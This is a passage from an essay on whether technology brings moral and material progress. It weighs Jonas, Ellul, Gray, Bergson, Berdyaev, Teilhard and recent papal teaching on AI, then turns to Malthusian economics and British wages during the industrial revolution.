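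A similar worry led Hans Jonas to the rule that when forecasts conflict, we should act on the worse one. According to the Gifford Lectures' summary of his reasoning, technology now affects people far away in place and time, it changes too fast for trial and error, and our predictions are poor although the stakes are enormous. He concluded that policy should aim for the least harm instead of the greatest good. He also thought nobody had a right to accept even a remote possibility of human extinction, or to tamper genetically with human nature.

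An invented case shows how this differs from ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Suppose a new technology would save 8 million lives but has a probability *p* of killing all 8 billion people now alive. The expected number of deaths is 8 billion × *p*, which equals the number of lives saved when *p* is 1 in 1,000. Someone who goes by expected numbers would accept the technology at any lower risk, but Jonas would refuse it even at one in a million. He can object that the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, and that people may gamble with what is theirs but not with everyone else's existence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys civilization.

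But refusing new technology also does harm. The engineer Samuel Florman, quoted in the Gifford Lectures, wrote that turning our backs on technological change would mean declaring ourselves satisfied with the world's present hunger and disease. His point applies to Jonas, though Florman was not writing about him. If someone forbids a vaccine, the people who die without it are easy to overlook, because nobody knows which of them it would have saved.

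Jonas's rule also cannot settle cases with prophecies of doom on both sides. If a government bans research on dangerous viruses for fear of an escape, someone can reply that a natural plague will kill millions whom the research could have saved. Choosing between these prophecies requires comparing how likely the two disasters are, and Jonas proposed the rule because such estimates are unreliable. The rule seems sound for the rare invention whose worst outcome is beyond recovery when the worst outcome of refusing it is not. His ban on genetic changes to human nature is harder to defend this way, since it could rule out cures for inherited diseases where nobody expects extinction.

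### Ellul's self-propelling technique

Unlike Jonas, Jacques Ellul thought that nobody was in a position to refuse. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) used "technique" to mean not just machinery but any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including economic planning, propaganda, psychoanalysis and even a way of chewing food that follows the science of nutrition. According to *Ellul and Technique*, he thought the decisive change came in the eighteenth century, when people began to look for the "one best means" in everything they did.

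The first of the argument's several steps is what Ellul called automatism, the claim that people do not really choose between technical methods. No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010) reprints a passage in which he gives the example of a surgical operation that used to be impossible. Once surgeons can perform it, he says, it is no longer a matter of choice. When several methods are available, he argues, people merely register which one is most efficient and take it, which a machine could do for them.

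Ellul called the next step self-augmentation. He argued that each discovery follows almost necessarily from earlier ones and that anyone sufficiently up to date can make it, so the inventor is only an incidental cause. He compared technical progress to counting, since you can always add 1 to any number. Discoveries in different fields also combine, so having more techniques makes more new ones possible. He called this growth geometric. The number of possible pairs does grow quickly, from 45 with ten techniques to 190 with twenty, but pairs alone don't grow geometrically, and most combinations are presumably useless.

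Finally, technique creates a need for more technique. It uses up coal, oil and even water, and only further inventions can make up for the loss. Condorcet would have seen those inventions as repairs, but Ellul thought they solved old problems by creating new ones.

The step about choice looks like the weakest. Methods can be ranked by efficiency only after someone has decided which results count. An operation may be the surest way to lengthen a patient's life and still make the last month of it terrible, so a patient can refuse it without having miscalculated.

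In his Gifford Lectures, Barbour adds cases in which politics decided the outcome. Public opposition did as much as rising costs to stop plans for new nuclear power stations in almost every Western country. In the United States, carmakers, oil companies, insurers, trade unions and road builders together blocked laws to support railways and public transport. He also cites a survey of journal articles, which found that philosophers, and historians who study broad trends, often claim that technology determines history, while scholars who study one machine in detail usually notice the competing interests behind its design.

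Ellul's own history is also a problem for his argument. He lists five conditions for the rise of modern technique, among them a growing population and a society loose enough to accept change. He grants that Germans and Russians may have made great inventions in the same period, but says their societies were too rigid to apply them. The British state took up a new way of making steel to get better warships. Institutions and purposes therefore made a great difference in this period, and Ellul has to explain when and why they stopped doing so.

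Ellul's defenders can reply that these examples concern single technologies. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* explains that Ellul thought the technical complex as a whole had outgrown human control, even if people could still govern parts of it. A country that gives up nuclear power will still choose its replacement, whether gas or windmills, by efficiency. When Ellul presented the argument at a conference, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong complained that he "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster", and Gerard Piel, the editor of Scientific American, suggested that the idea of technique was too broad. Piel's objection seems more serious, because if laws and public campaigns count as techniques whenever they succeed, nothing could show that people had regained control.

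Part of Ellul's argument still holds. A firm or an army that turns down a more efficient method may lose to one that adopts it, and Ellul himself says that the British government first turned to technique because it was competing with Napoleon. But this pressure comes from rivals, and rivals can sometimes agree to hold back together, as they did over atmospheric nuclear tests.

### Gray and the loss of moral gains

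In *An illusion with a future*, Gray (2004) argues for pessimism without assuming that technology runs itself. Scientific knowledge accumulates, but ethics and politics, he argues, are practical skills that each generation has to relearn and can easily lose. People use these skills to cope with conflicts between human needs, which hardly change. The conflicts are permanent because good things clash, as justice does with mercy, and freedom from arbitrary power with the avoidance of anarchy. People therefore bring better tools to the same conflicts. Gray accepts that some periods are better than others, but he expects gains and losses to alternate forever.

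He is unfair to at least one predecessor, Russell, whom he lists among the thinkers who expected society to advance along with science. He says none of them imagined that moral life could go backwards while knowledge grew quickly, but Russell had warned in *Icarus* that science threatened to destroy civilisation.

The obvious reply to Gray is that some moral gains have lasted. He raises it himself when he asks whether people would have abolished slavery or prohibited torture without the hope of a better future. He takes this to show that belief in progress can be a benign illusion. But if the gains last, the hope was correct to that extent. No government now legally recognises the ownership of people, although many of the most admired past societies did. Legal abolition has outlasted two world wars and many revolutions.

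Gray could point to the forced labour camps of Hitler and Stalin, or to American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, which became a scandal in the year of his essay. Those cases show that people can break a norm on a large scale, but not that the norm has gone. Governments that lie about their camps evidently think it still has some force, though Rousseau would have said they were keeping up only the appearance of virtue.

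The contrast between science and ethics is also less sharp than Gray makes it. Every generation has to learn calculus from scratch too. Books and schools preserve it, much as courts and constitutions preserve the rule against slavery, and Ellul notes that technical procedures also disappear when a society collapses. The more important difference may be that hardly anyone stands to gain if people forget calculus, whereas somebody can always profit from bringing back forced labour. People therefore have to keep defending moral gains. This view is less bleak than Gray's, but it still counts against the idea that improvement is automatic.

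### What correction would consist of

Rousseau wanted fewer scholars, and he wanted the best of them to advise kings. People of modest talent should take up useful trades instead, and academies should insist on good morals and set prize questions that encourage virtue. His examples of great minds in government were Cicero, a consul of Rome, and Francis Bacon, a chancellor of England. He expected nations to remain wretched as long as power and wisdom remained separate. His plan gives the king better advisers but leaves him in power, so it only works if he wants good advice.

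Haldane and Russell both put their hopes in world government. Haldane expected fear of war to bring it about, and wanted a morality that people would keep revising as their powers grew. Russell thought the minimum needed was an agreement between national industries to share out the world's markets and raw materials, but he did not expect rich men who enjoyed competing to sign one. He expected one group, perhaps the United States, to impose world government by force, rule harshly at first, and relax once it felt safe. It is hard to see why it would relax, given what he says about the love of power. Russell ended by wondering whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

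For Anders and Jonas, correction mainly means restraint. Anders wanted people to train their moral imagination deliberately and to refuse work whose results they could not bear to picture. Jonas wanted governments to forbid the most dangerous ventures. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he considered whether an autocratic state might be better than a democracy at imposing the sacrifices this would require. But an autocrat can impose the wrong sacrifices just as easily, and voters cannot remove him if he does.

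Gray and Ellul offer much less. Gray would like countries to choose economic systems that suit their own histories and to go easier on the planet, but he doubts that such plans survive once people fear for their energy and water. He thinks we can perhaps, at most, temper our fate. Ellul asked whether human beings still had any authority over the masses they had set in motion, and wanted a better basis for saying yes than "ill-founded declarations of hope".

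Barbour would give citizens a larger part in assessing technologies and making laws about them. The Gifford Lectures also describe the view of the political scientist Langdon Winner, who doubts that it matters much whether politicians, capitalists or socialist managers are nominally in charge if they all have to meet the requirements of the same technical system.

Russell had a different doubt, about whether people who could make rulers kinder would want to. He imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap all the world's rulers on one day and inject them with a substance that fills them with kindness. But the physiologists would have to take the drug themselves before they would want to do this. Otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting soldiers to make them ferocious.

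## The providentialist case: technology is made good by spiritual growth

Providentialists start from the difficulty that Russell's physiologists faced. If power has outgrown good will, people can't rely on the good will they already have to close the gap. Providentialists look to God for more of it, though they disagree about how certain a good outcome is. The French philosopher Henri Bergson did not promise one. The Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev thought it depended on a free decision that people could carry out only with God's help. Emmanuel Mounier, a French Catholic, was sure only of how history would end, and Teilhard came closest to treating success as guaranteed.

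### Bergson's larger body

In *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion*, Bergson (1932) distinguished two kinds of religion. Static religion holds a group together, and its gods fight for the city that worships them. Dynamic religion is the religion of mystics, who feel they are instruments of a God who loves everyone equally. Bergson did not expect many people to become mystics, but he thought that when one appears, the rest of us feel we ought to follow, even if we don't.

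In a few pages at the end of the book, Bergson argues that nature gave human beings the intelligence to make tools, and that tools are artificial organs, as a workman's hammer extends his arm. For a long time these organs ran on muscle, wind and water. Then engines released the energy that coal and oil had stored for millions of years, and mankind's collective body grew out of all proportion. The soul stayed as it was, "too small to fill it, too weak to guide it". Bergson thought the great social and international problems of his day were all forms of this gap, and that efforts to solve them failed because they lacked moral energy. He concluded that "the body, now larger, calls for a bigger soul". He expected the body to grow further, and wrote, thirteen years before Hiroshima, that human powers would be limitless once science could release the energy in a particle of matter.

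The soul's size is a metaphor, and the most natural reading of it starts from Bergson's view that people have an inborn loyalty to their own group. This loyalty did limited harm when people could fight only their neighbours, but bombers let them attack another continent. On this reading, the gap is between the people we can affect and the people we care about. Russell had said something similar about rivalry. Spencer expected the instinct to fade, but Bergson could not, because he rejected the idea that children inherit habits their parents acquired. If he was right, every generation is born loyal to its own group and has to learn a wider loyalty.

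Just before the line about the bigger soul, Bergson argued that spiritual love needs machines. Mystics want to reach everyone, and he asked how their love could spread among people obsessed by the fear of hunger. He thought people must use matter as a support if they want to rise above it, and that only powerful equipment gives them enough support. "In other words," he wrote, "the mystical summons up the mechanical." He accepted that machines could raise material welfare and thought that welfare made moral growth possible, but he denied that it was enough.

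He said machinery had not yet done this work because somebody had made a mistake at the railway points and sent it down the wrong track. Industry made whatever would sell. It encouraged luxury, favoured the towns over the countryside and widened the gap between employers and workers, while millions never got enough to eat. He did not mind that factory goods were all alike, and was content to wear the same hat as everybody else if mass production gave people time to furnish their minds as they pleased.

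Bergson gives little historical evidence that spiritual yearning set off the age of invention. He notes that the Reformation, the Renaissance and the first signs of the inventive impulse date from the same period, and says only that a connection is "not impossible". His claim about hunger is also hard to reconcile with his own account of the Middle Ages, when an ascetic ideal predominated although people were much poorer. He could answer that the ideal spread only as a diluted indifference to comfort, which isn't the same as love for strangers. Still, the claim makes sense as a point about what hungry people have time for, and Condorcet had made the same point about labourers' families.

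Bergson thought people might tire of luxury. Sailors once risked their lives for cloves and cinnamon that any grocer later sold for pence, and he suspected that the craving for motor cars as a mark of status would pass too. He proposed a law of "twofold frenzy", by which societies pursue one tendency to the brink of disaster and then pursue its opposite just as wildly. Medieval asceticism had given way to the race for comfort, so a return to simplicity seemed likely. One such reversal is not much evidence for a law, and Bergson did not rely on it heavily. He wrote that the return was not certain, because humanity's future depends on people themselves.

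A more serious difficulty is that religious fervour can also make powerful people more dangerous. Bergson knew this, and he explained nations' claims to divine missions as the old city gods described in the language of the mystics. True mysticism, he said, seeks power over things so that people will have less power over each other. This gives us a test, but it is hard to apply. Earlier in the book he lists Joan of Arc among the great Christian mystics, though she is best known for leading a national army.

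### Berdyaev against indifference and fear

The Soviet government had expelled Berdyaev from Russia in 1922, and he published his essay on technology in a Russian journal in Paris. Berdyaev (1933), in *Man and Machine*, complained that Christians had only two attitudes to the subject. Most of them thought technology was the business of engineers and enjoyed its comforts without seeing any religious question in it. A minority saw in it the triumph of the Antichrist. He called the first attitude lazy, and he traced the second to fear, remarking that Russian Orthodox Christians were quick to announce the end of the world whenever something broke with their habits. (The investor Peter Thiel has since reversed the charge, in lectures that look for the Antichrist among those who would stop technology.)

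Berdyaev bases his own view on a distinction between an organism and an organisation. An organism is born, grows as a whole and has its purpose within it. An organisation, such as a clock or a factory, consists of parts that people put together to serve their own purposes. He argued that people's bodies and feelings had adapted to living mostly among organisms. Now people had filled the world with organised things, to which they had not adapted and which had their own inertia. By rationalising industry, factory owners had produced mass unemployment, which nobody wanted. Berdyaev thought a technical age would also press people to become organised things themselves, as Frederick Taylor's methods already did in factories.

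He did not think anyone could go back. People who reject technology usually defend an earlier version of it: they refuse to fly but take the train, or love silent films but can't bear talkies. The older world they miss also depended on slavery and the exploitation of animals. He cites a poem in which Pushkin describes the charm of a Russian village and then remembers that its people are serfs. Machines could free people from such work. He thought that even the loosening of old habits could be good for religion, since people who had gone to church only because their village did would now have to decide for themselves.

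So he expected technology to damage the soul, by which he meant the life of feeling, while provoking the spirit to respond. He left open whether the response would be strong enough. He predicted that a handful of people who held the secrets of some new technology might be able to hold all mankind hostage. He argued that once anyone has such power, everything depends on what kind of person they are. He also imagined a future in which perfect machines go on producing goods and broadcasting our ancestors' speeches after the last human being has become superfluous and vanished.

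Yet Berdyaev insisted that even the Apocalypse was avoidable. Here he followed Nikolai Fedorov, an eccentric nineteenth-century Russian thinker who believed that Christians should use science to conquer death and resurrect everyone who had ever died. Berdyaev valued the idea behind this project, that biblical prophecies of doom describe what will happen only if people fail to act. Jonas later used forecasts of disaster in a similar way, as reasons to prevent it. But unlike Jonas, Berdyaev thought the human spirit would cope with technology only if it was united with God.

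Berdyaev seems to contradict himself about who is responsible for technology's effects. In one passage he writes that the machine dictates its own laws and tells people that it can do without them. In another he says "the machine is not to blame for anything" and that accusing it is beneath human dignity. The two passages are consistent if the first describes what happens when people stop choosing. Walking is difficult in a town rebuilt around the car, for example, but people are responsible for having rebuilt it that way. Ellul, by contrast, thought the whole technical system had moved beyond anyone's control.

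Berdyaev says much less about what a spiritually stronger society would do in practice. He says that pity for living things must limit the power of technology, but not which machines it would rule out. In *Reading Nikolai Berdyaev's 'Man and Machine'*, his translator, Walker Trimble (2023), concedes that his positions are popularising and dated. That is true of his remarks on cinema and the nervousness of the jazz age, but his worry about a handful of people holding technical secrets is still relevant.

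### Mounier's tragic optimism

In the early 1930s Berdyaev influenced a group of young French writers whom historians call the non-conformists. As *Berdiaev et la technique* explains, they thought assembly lines and scientific management made people slaves of the machine, and they connected this with capitalism, materialism and America. Mounier, who founded the review *Esprit* in 1932, belonged to the group, but after the war he became impatient with such complaints. In *La Petite Peur du XXe siècle* ("The Little Fear of the Twentieth Century", 1948), he compared his contemporaries' dread of machines and bombs with the terror said to have seized Europe around the year 1000.

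Mounier broke the idea of progress into four claims: that history has a meaning, that it moves towards human liberation despite setbacks, that modern science and technology are a decisive stage in that movement, and that human beings have the task of bringing that liberation about. He thought a Christian could accept all four. But the Christian story reaches its happy ending through a crucifixion, so the ending doesn't rule out catastrophe on the way. He called this attitude tragic optimism.

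Mounier applied it to the atomic bomb. As long as people could not destroy themselves, mankind had a future whether it wanted one or not. Now it would have to choose to go on living, and he thought its maturity began with that choice. Bergson had ended his book on nearly the same thought, that people must first decide whether they want to go on living.

The trouble with tragic optimism is that no event could count against it. A century of peace and a nuclear war would both be compatible with victory at the end of time. Mounier would probably have accepted this, because he was describing how a believer should face the future, not forecasting it. His attitude guards against both Ellul's near-despair and Spencer's complacency. But it gives someone without his faith no grounds for optimism, since most of what Mounier could observe in 1948 was tragic.

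### Teilhard and the problem of evil

Teilhard did offer a forecast in *The Phenomenon of Man*, which his friends published in 1955, after his death. He argued that living matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex. Cells led to animals with nervous systems, then to people, who know that they know. Since then, he thought, evolution had continued mainly in what he called the noosphere, the layer of thought that surrounds the planet. People can't spread out for ever on a round earth, so they press against each other as their numbers grow, and roads, radio and eventually electronic computers join their minds into something like a single brain.

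He saw that this pressure might produce an anthill, and thought the totalitarian states had built one. He argued that uniting people without crushing them takes love, which makes each partner more distinct, and that people can love mankind as a whole only if it has a personal centre. He called this centre Omega and identified it with Christ.

Free choice has a small place in this scheme. Teilhard allowed that evil might grow alongside good until the end, and that part of mankind might refuse to join. But he held that man must reach the goal, "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly". One way to make sense of this is to suppose that each attempt at human unity has only a 1% chance of success. Over a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. Success is then practically certain, even though nobody is forced to do anything. But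 if each attempt also has a 1% chance of ending in a disaster that allows no further attempts, the chance that success comes first falls to one half. So Teilhard's confidence depends on mankind always surviving its failures, and he wrote much of his work before anyone had reason to doubt that it would.

The Catholic philosopher Gabriel Marcel also challenged Teilhard in a public debate in Paris in 1947. According to the biography by Mary and Ellen Lukas (1977), Marcel brought up the doctors who had experimented on prisoners at Dachau. Teilhard would not let even this shake his belief in progress. He said that man, to become fully man, must have tried everything, and that the species was still very young. Marcel cried "Prometheus!", and Teilhard answered that he meant only man as God had made him.

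Marcel's example is a good one because the Dachau doctors had medical training, assistants and a state that coordinated their work, which is the kind of organisation that Teilhard expected to raise consciousness. One of Teilhard's replies, in an appendix to *The Phenomenon of Man*, is that a world that develops by trial and error is statistically bound to contain failures and suffering. That may explain why there is evil, but it gives no reason to think that good will outweigh it. His stronger reply is that the doctors belonged to the anthill, where people are organised without love. But if technology can organise people without love, Teilhard has to give up the idea that the process producing the machines will also produce spiritual growth, and his position becomes much like Berdyaev's.

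Barbour's complaint that Teilhard neglected economic power leads to the same conclusion. A radio network can join minds, but in Teilhard's lifetime Joseph Goebbels used one to join them behind Hitler. A defender could reply that Teilhard was thinking in millions of years, and that over such a span it hardly matters who owns the network at any particular time. This reply closely resembles Haldane's appeal to the student of geology, and it is just as little comfort to the people alive in the meantime.

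### From Guardini to Leo XIV

Recent popes have taken more from Romano Guardini, an Italian-born German priest, than from Teilhard. In *Letters from Lake Como* (1927), Guardini compared a sailing boat with a steamer. The sailor masters the wind but has to feel it and respond to it, whereas the steamer drives through the water almost regardless of the weather. Guardini regretted the loss of this contact with nature, but in the last letter he concluded that people needed a stronger and more human technology and could not get it by retreating. He was more anxious in *The End of the Modern World* (1950), where he wrote that modern people had acquired enormous power and nobody had trained them to use it well.

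Pope Francis, who had once begun a thesis on Guardini, quoted that judgement in *Laudato si'* (2015), his encyclical (a teaching letter to the whole Church) on the environment. He added that the growth of technology had not brought growth in responsibility, values and conscience, which is the same gap Bergson described. He blamed the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of treating everything as an object to control. This habit works well in a laboratory, and people then carry it over into economics, politics and their dealings with each other. As a result, they accept each new technique for its profit and assume that the market or a later invention will deal with the damage.

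The idea resembles Ellul's technique and has some of its breadth, and using one paradigm to explain climate change, loneliness and ugly buildings risks explaining too much. Unlike Ellul, Francis thought that people can step outside the paradigm and sometimes do. His example was cooperatives of small producers who choose less polluting methods and a less consumerist way of living together. He wrote that nobody was suggesting a return to the Stone Age, but that people needed to slow down.

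In January 2025 two Vatican departments applied this teaching to AI in a note called *Antiqua et nova*. It contrasts human intelligence, which belongs to a living body, grows through relationships and seeks the truth for its own sake, with systems that perform particular intellectual tasks. It also repeats a question John Paul II asked in 1979, whether progress makes people better, meaning more spiritually mature, more responsible and readier to help the weakest. An optimist must be able to answer yes, but John Paul thought the answer was still open.

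Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, the letter on factory labour that began modern Catholic social teaching. Its subtitle refers to safeguarding the human person "in the time of artificial intelligence". A Catholic Outlook commentary, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, notes that earlier popes had treated the media, the internet and AI as subjects for Catholic teaching, while Leo rethinks all the principles of that teaching in light of AI, from the common good to social justice. The commentator thinks the issue is whether human intelligence will remain human when people are tempted to pursue performance above everything else.

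*'The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine'* (Leo XIV, 2026), a selection of passages printed in the Tablet, begins with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building "the city in which God and humanity dwell together". In Genesis, the people of Babel have one language and a new building method, and they try to make a name for themselves with a tower that reaches heaven. Leo contrasts them with Nehemiah, who led the Jews in rebuilding the walls of Jerusalem. Both stories are about construction, so the choice concerns why people build and who takes part, rather than whether to use technology. In the Book of Nehemiah, families repair the stretch of wall nearest their own houses, and when the poor protest that they must sell their children to pay their debts, Nehemiah makes the rich give back what they have taken.

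Nehemiah's rebuilding of Jerusalem is a better image than it first appears, because the spiritual renewal comes with debt relief and a division of labour. But Nehemiah built the wall to protect one people from its neighbours, and he told some of those neighbours that they had no share in Jerusalem. His God resembles the city god that Bergson described. Leo wants each generation to make fraternity possible, which would require a city more open to outsiders.

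Leo also holds that technology is "never neutral". This need only mean that a design reflects the priorities of whoever paid for it. A program that ranks job applicants by how similar they are to past employees favours the kind of people the firm already hired, whatever its present managers want. Leo agrees with Barbour's contextualists on this, but he goes further by saying that the priority should be the dignity each person has as God's creature, whether or not they are useful.

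This is also why he opposes transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The Christian tradition doesn't object to the wish to become more than human, since it teaches that people can share in the life of God, and Bergson even called the universe "a machine for the making of gods". Leo answers that this transformation comes through grace, the help that God gives freely, and that nobody can manufacture it. A transhumanist might reply that a cure for dementia doesn't compete with grace, and most Catholics would agree. The disagreement is about someone who comes to see frailty and dependence as defects, and then sees frail and dependent people the same way.

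The Vatican has already asked for specific rules on AI that a legislator could support without believing in God. *Antiqua et nova* says that the people and companies who develop and use an AI system must answer for what it does, that nobody should pass off AI as a person, and that decisions about a patient's treatment must stay with human beings. It also says that employers should not use AI to strip workers of skill or keep them under constant surveillance. In 2024, Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and he asked them to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

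### What is left without God

An atheist can accept most of the diagnosis. Haldane and Anders both asked for moral growth without expecting help from God. If we take God out of Bergson's argument, technology has still extended our powers without widening our loyalties, and we still need wider ones. But we lose the reason to expect that anyone will meet that need. Bergson describes mystics as loving strangers because they feel God's love passing through them. Someone who thinks the mystics are mistaken about this can still admire what they do, but has to find another explanation of how they do it and work out whether other people could learn it. We need evidence to tell whether prayer, meditation or moral education changes how people behave.

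The providentialist can also say that secular reformers rely on Christian ideas more than they admit. Löwith accused believers in progress of keeping the Christian happy ending while leaving out the God who brings it about. The same criticism applies to anyone who assumes that moral growth must be possible because we need it. It is a fair criticism of Teilhard's secular admirers, who like the global brain and leave out Omega, but it doesn't apply to someone who thinks that moral growth is possible, hard and not guaranteed. God's usefulness to the argument also doesn't show that he exists. Berdyaev says that the spirit will fail without God, but if there is no God, the right conclusion may be that it will fail.

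Bergson worried about depending on a great mystic who might not appear, and he proposed an odd collection of substitutes. He hoped medical science would persuade people to eat more simply, which would simplify farming and trade. He expected that as women became men's equals, both sexes would spend less on luxury. He also put surprising trust in psychical research. Investigators had collected thousands of statements about telepathy, and he thought such research might one day prove that the mind survives death. He believed that people who were certain of this would lose interest in most of their pleasures and feel joy instead. Later experiments have not given telepathy the support he expected. It is also hard to see why certainty of survival would make people gentler, since many people who were certain of heaven have killed for it.

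If none of this worked, Bergson expected "more and more numerous and vexatious regulations", each getting round one more obstacle that human nature poses to civilisation. He meant this as a warning, but a secular reader might find it an acceptable plan. Laws against poisonous matches protected workers' jaws without requiring the manufacturers to become better people.

### The charge of vagueness

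That example is the basis of the last objection, that providentialists ask for better people when they should ask for better institutions. The objection easily applies to Bergson, who wanted a "central, organizing intelligence" to coordinate industry with agriculture and give machines their proper place, but did not say who would run it or how anyone could remove them. When his book came out, Soviet planners were coordinating the two by seizing grain to pay for factories, and millions of people starved.

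A providentialist can reply that the Soviet case supports him, since the planners were well organised but had no pity. He can add that somebody has to start good institutions. Nine of the twelve men who founded the London committee against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers, and the law followed their campaign. Both points seem right, but they show only that the spirit is needed at the start. The great advantage of a law is that it also binds people who have not changed at all. Bergson had some experience of institutions, having chaired the League of Nations' committee on intellectual cooperation in the 1920s, but he used little of it in his last chapter.

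The charge of vagueness is least fair to the Bahá'ís, whose religion began in nineteenth-century Persia and teaches that all mankind is one. In December 1919 'Abdu'l-Bahá, the son of the founder, wrote to a peace organisation at The Hague. He called material civilisation a means of human progress, and compared it to the glass of a lamp, which stays dark until "divine civilisation" provides the light. He wrote that material civilisation alone had produced battleships, dynamite and bombers, and that nobody would have invented such weapons if the two had gone together. This is too simple, because Alfred Nobel developed dynamite to blast rock, which even the most loving society would need to do to build tunnels.

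But 'Abdu'l-Bahá also proposed a supreme tribunal to settle disputes between nations. Each country's parliament would choose two or three delegates, with more for larger populations, and the government and head of state would confirm them. The delegates would elect the tribunal from among themselves. If a government ignored a ruling, all the others would act against it together. He thought the new League of Nations was too weak to do this, and he was right. Like Mounier, the Bahá'ís are certain of the outcome but not of how it will be reached. Their governing body wrote in 1985 that peace would come either after unimaginable horrors or by an act of common will, and that people could choose which.

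'Abdu'l-Bahá saw a weakness in the plan. Other governments will not reliably punish an aggressor who is their ally or their best customer, so he said a secure peace also needed what he called unity of conscience. A tribunal can keep the peace among nations that mostly want it, and it can make cheating riskier for the rest. But somebody still has to persuade the great powers to join, and in 1919 the United States Senate had just refused to enter even the League.

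## Does technology raise living standards by itself?

In his essay attacking Condorcet, Malthus argued that better farming could not make ordinary people richer for long, because they would raise more children, who would consume the gain. If this is a fair description of most of history, technical progress brought no lasting rise in living standards for thousands of years, and optimists have to explain what changed.

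### The Malthusian trap

Economists put Malthus's idea into a short formula:

y = A(X/L)^α

Here y is income per head, A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land and L is the number of people. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much crowding lowers income per head. Land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less output than the one before. Population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below.

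Suppose α is 0.5 and 100 people live on 100 units of land with technology A of 1. Income per person is 1, which is also the subsistence level. A better plough then doubles A, so income rises to 2 and families raise more children. Income falls to about 1.41 when the population reaches 200, and returns to 1 when it reaches 400. The population then stops growing, at four times its original size and with the same income per person as before the plough.

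"Subsistence" can mean an income above near-starvation. In the model in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011), parents spend a fixed share of their income on children, and income settles where each adult raises one surviving child. That level depends on what a child costs and how much parents want children, not on technology. Unlike a better plough, a custom of marrying late could therefore raise living standards permanently. A plague would make the survivors richer until their numbers recovered.

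Ashraf and Galor also tested the theory. If it is right, the technically advanced countries of 1500 should have been more crowded than the rest but no richer. Because crowded places may also invent more, Ashraf and Galor measured technology by how long ago a country's people had taken up farming. That date depended partly on the luck of how many wild plants and animals in the region could be domesticated. Across the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Countries with more fertile land were also more crowded but not detectably richer.

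With only 31 countries, the margin of error for the effect on income runs from about −0.1% to 0.4%, so advanced countries could have been modestly richer. The population figures are a worse problem. They come from a popular atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, and Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that most of its numbers before 1500 are little more than guesses. For example, the atlas gives Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. McEvedy and Jones often estimated a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. If they assumed that old farming countries must have been crowded, a study using their figures would show that pattern even if it wasn't real.

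England has much better records. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimate that English productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. They also find that population growth pulled wages down only weakly, so wages could stay away from subsistence for long periods. The trap seems to have been real but weaker than the formula suggests.

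The formula also shows two ways out. One is faster technical progress. With α at 0.5, a population growing by 1% a year cancels out technology growing by 0.5% a year, but any faster growth in technology leaves some gain. The other is for people to stop having more children as they get richer. French couples began to have smaller families in the late eighteenth century, before modern contraceptives existed, and most of Europe followed a century later. Condorcet had expected something like this. Historians still argue about why it happened, but better machines alone don't explain it.

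### Engels' pause

Escaping the trap did not immediately make British workers much richer. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described Britain's factory owners as growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this period of slow wage growth after him. On the figures Allen used, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

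Allen thinks technology caused both the pause and its end. The new machines made capital more valuable, and the annual return on it rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested part of their profits. Eventually there was enough capital to make full use of the new methods, and from then on wages rose along with productivity. If he is right, the gains did reach workers by default, but not until those who had entered the mills in 1800 were old or dead.

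Other historians doubt that the pause was so severe. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) finds no good reason to prefer either estimate to Allen's. Crafts used wage data close to Allen's, but combined them with newer estimates of output and prices. He found that output per worker rose by 43.9% from 1770 to 1840, while the purchasing power of earnings rose by 27.1%. Labour's share of national income fell only slightly, from 61% to 59%. The share going to profits grew, mainly at the expense of landlords.

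Wages could lag behind output while workers kept their share because cotton cloth and other British manufactures became cheaper much faster than the things workers spent most of their money on. Their pay kept up with the value of what they made, which grew more slowly than the quantity.

According to Crafts, wages grew slowly mostly because productivity did. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers, and before 1830 steam power added almost nothing to productivity across the economy. Bouscasse and colleagues blame rapid population growth, as Malthus might have. The two explanations are compatible. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year, more than twice the rate the older economy could have sustained without a fall in wages. Crafts estimates that this growth would once have cut real wages by about 25%, but they rose by almost 12%.

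This is better evidence for the optimist than the wage figures suggest at first, because without the new methods most workers would probably have been much poorer. But it is only an average. When machines began to spin cheap yarn, hand-loom weavers were in great demand, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 the weavers' pay was back to 75 pence. The number of hand-loom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

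### Acemoglu and Johnson on who gets the gains

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson built a general theory on episodes like this in *Power and Progress* (2023). In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2025) notes that the book spans a thousand years but deals mostly with the industrial revolution and after. He also complains that people who debate AI seldom ask who will win and who will lose, a question Acemoglu and Johnson ask about every technology.

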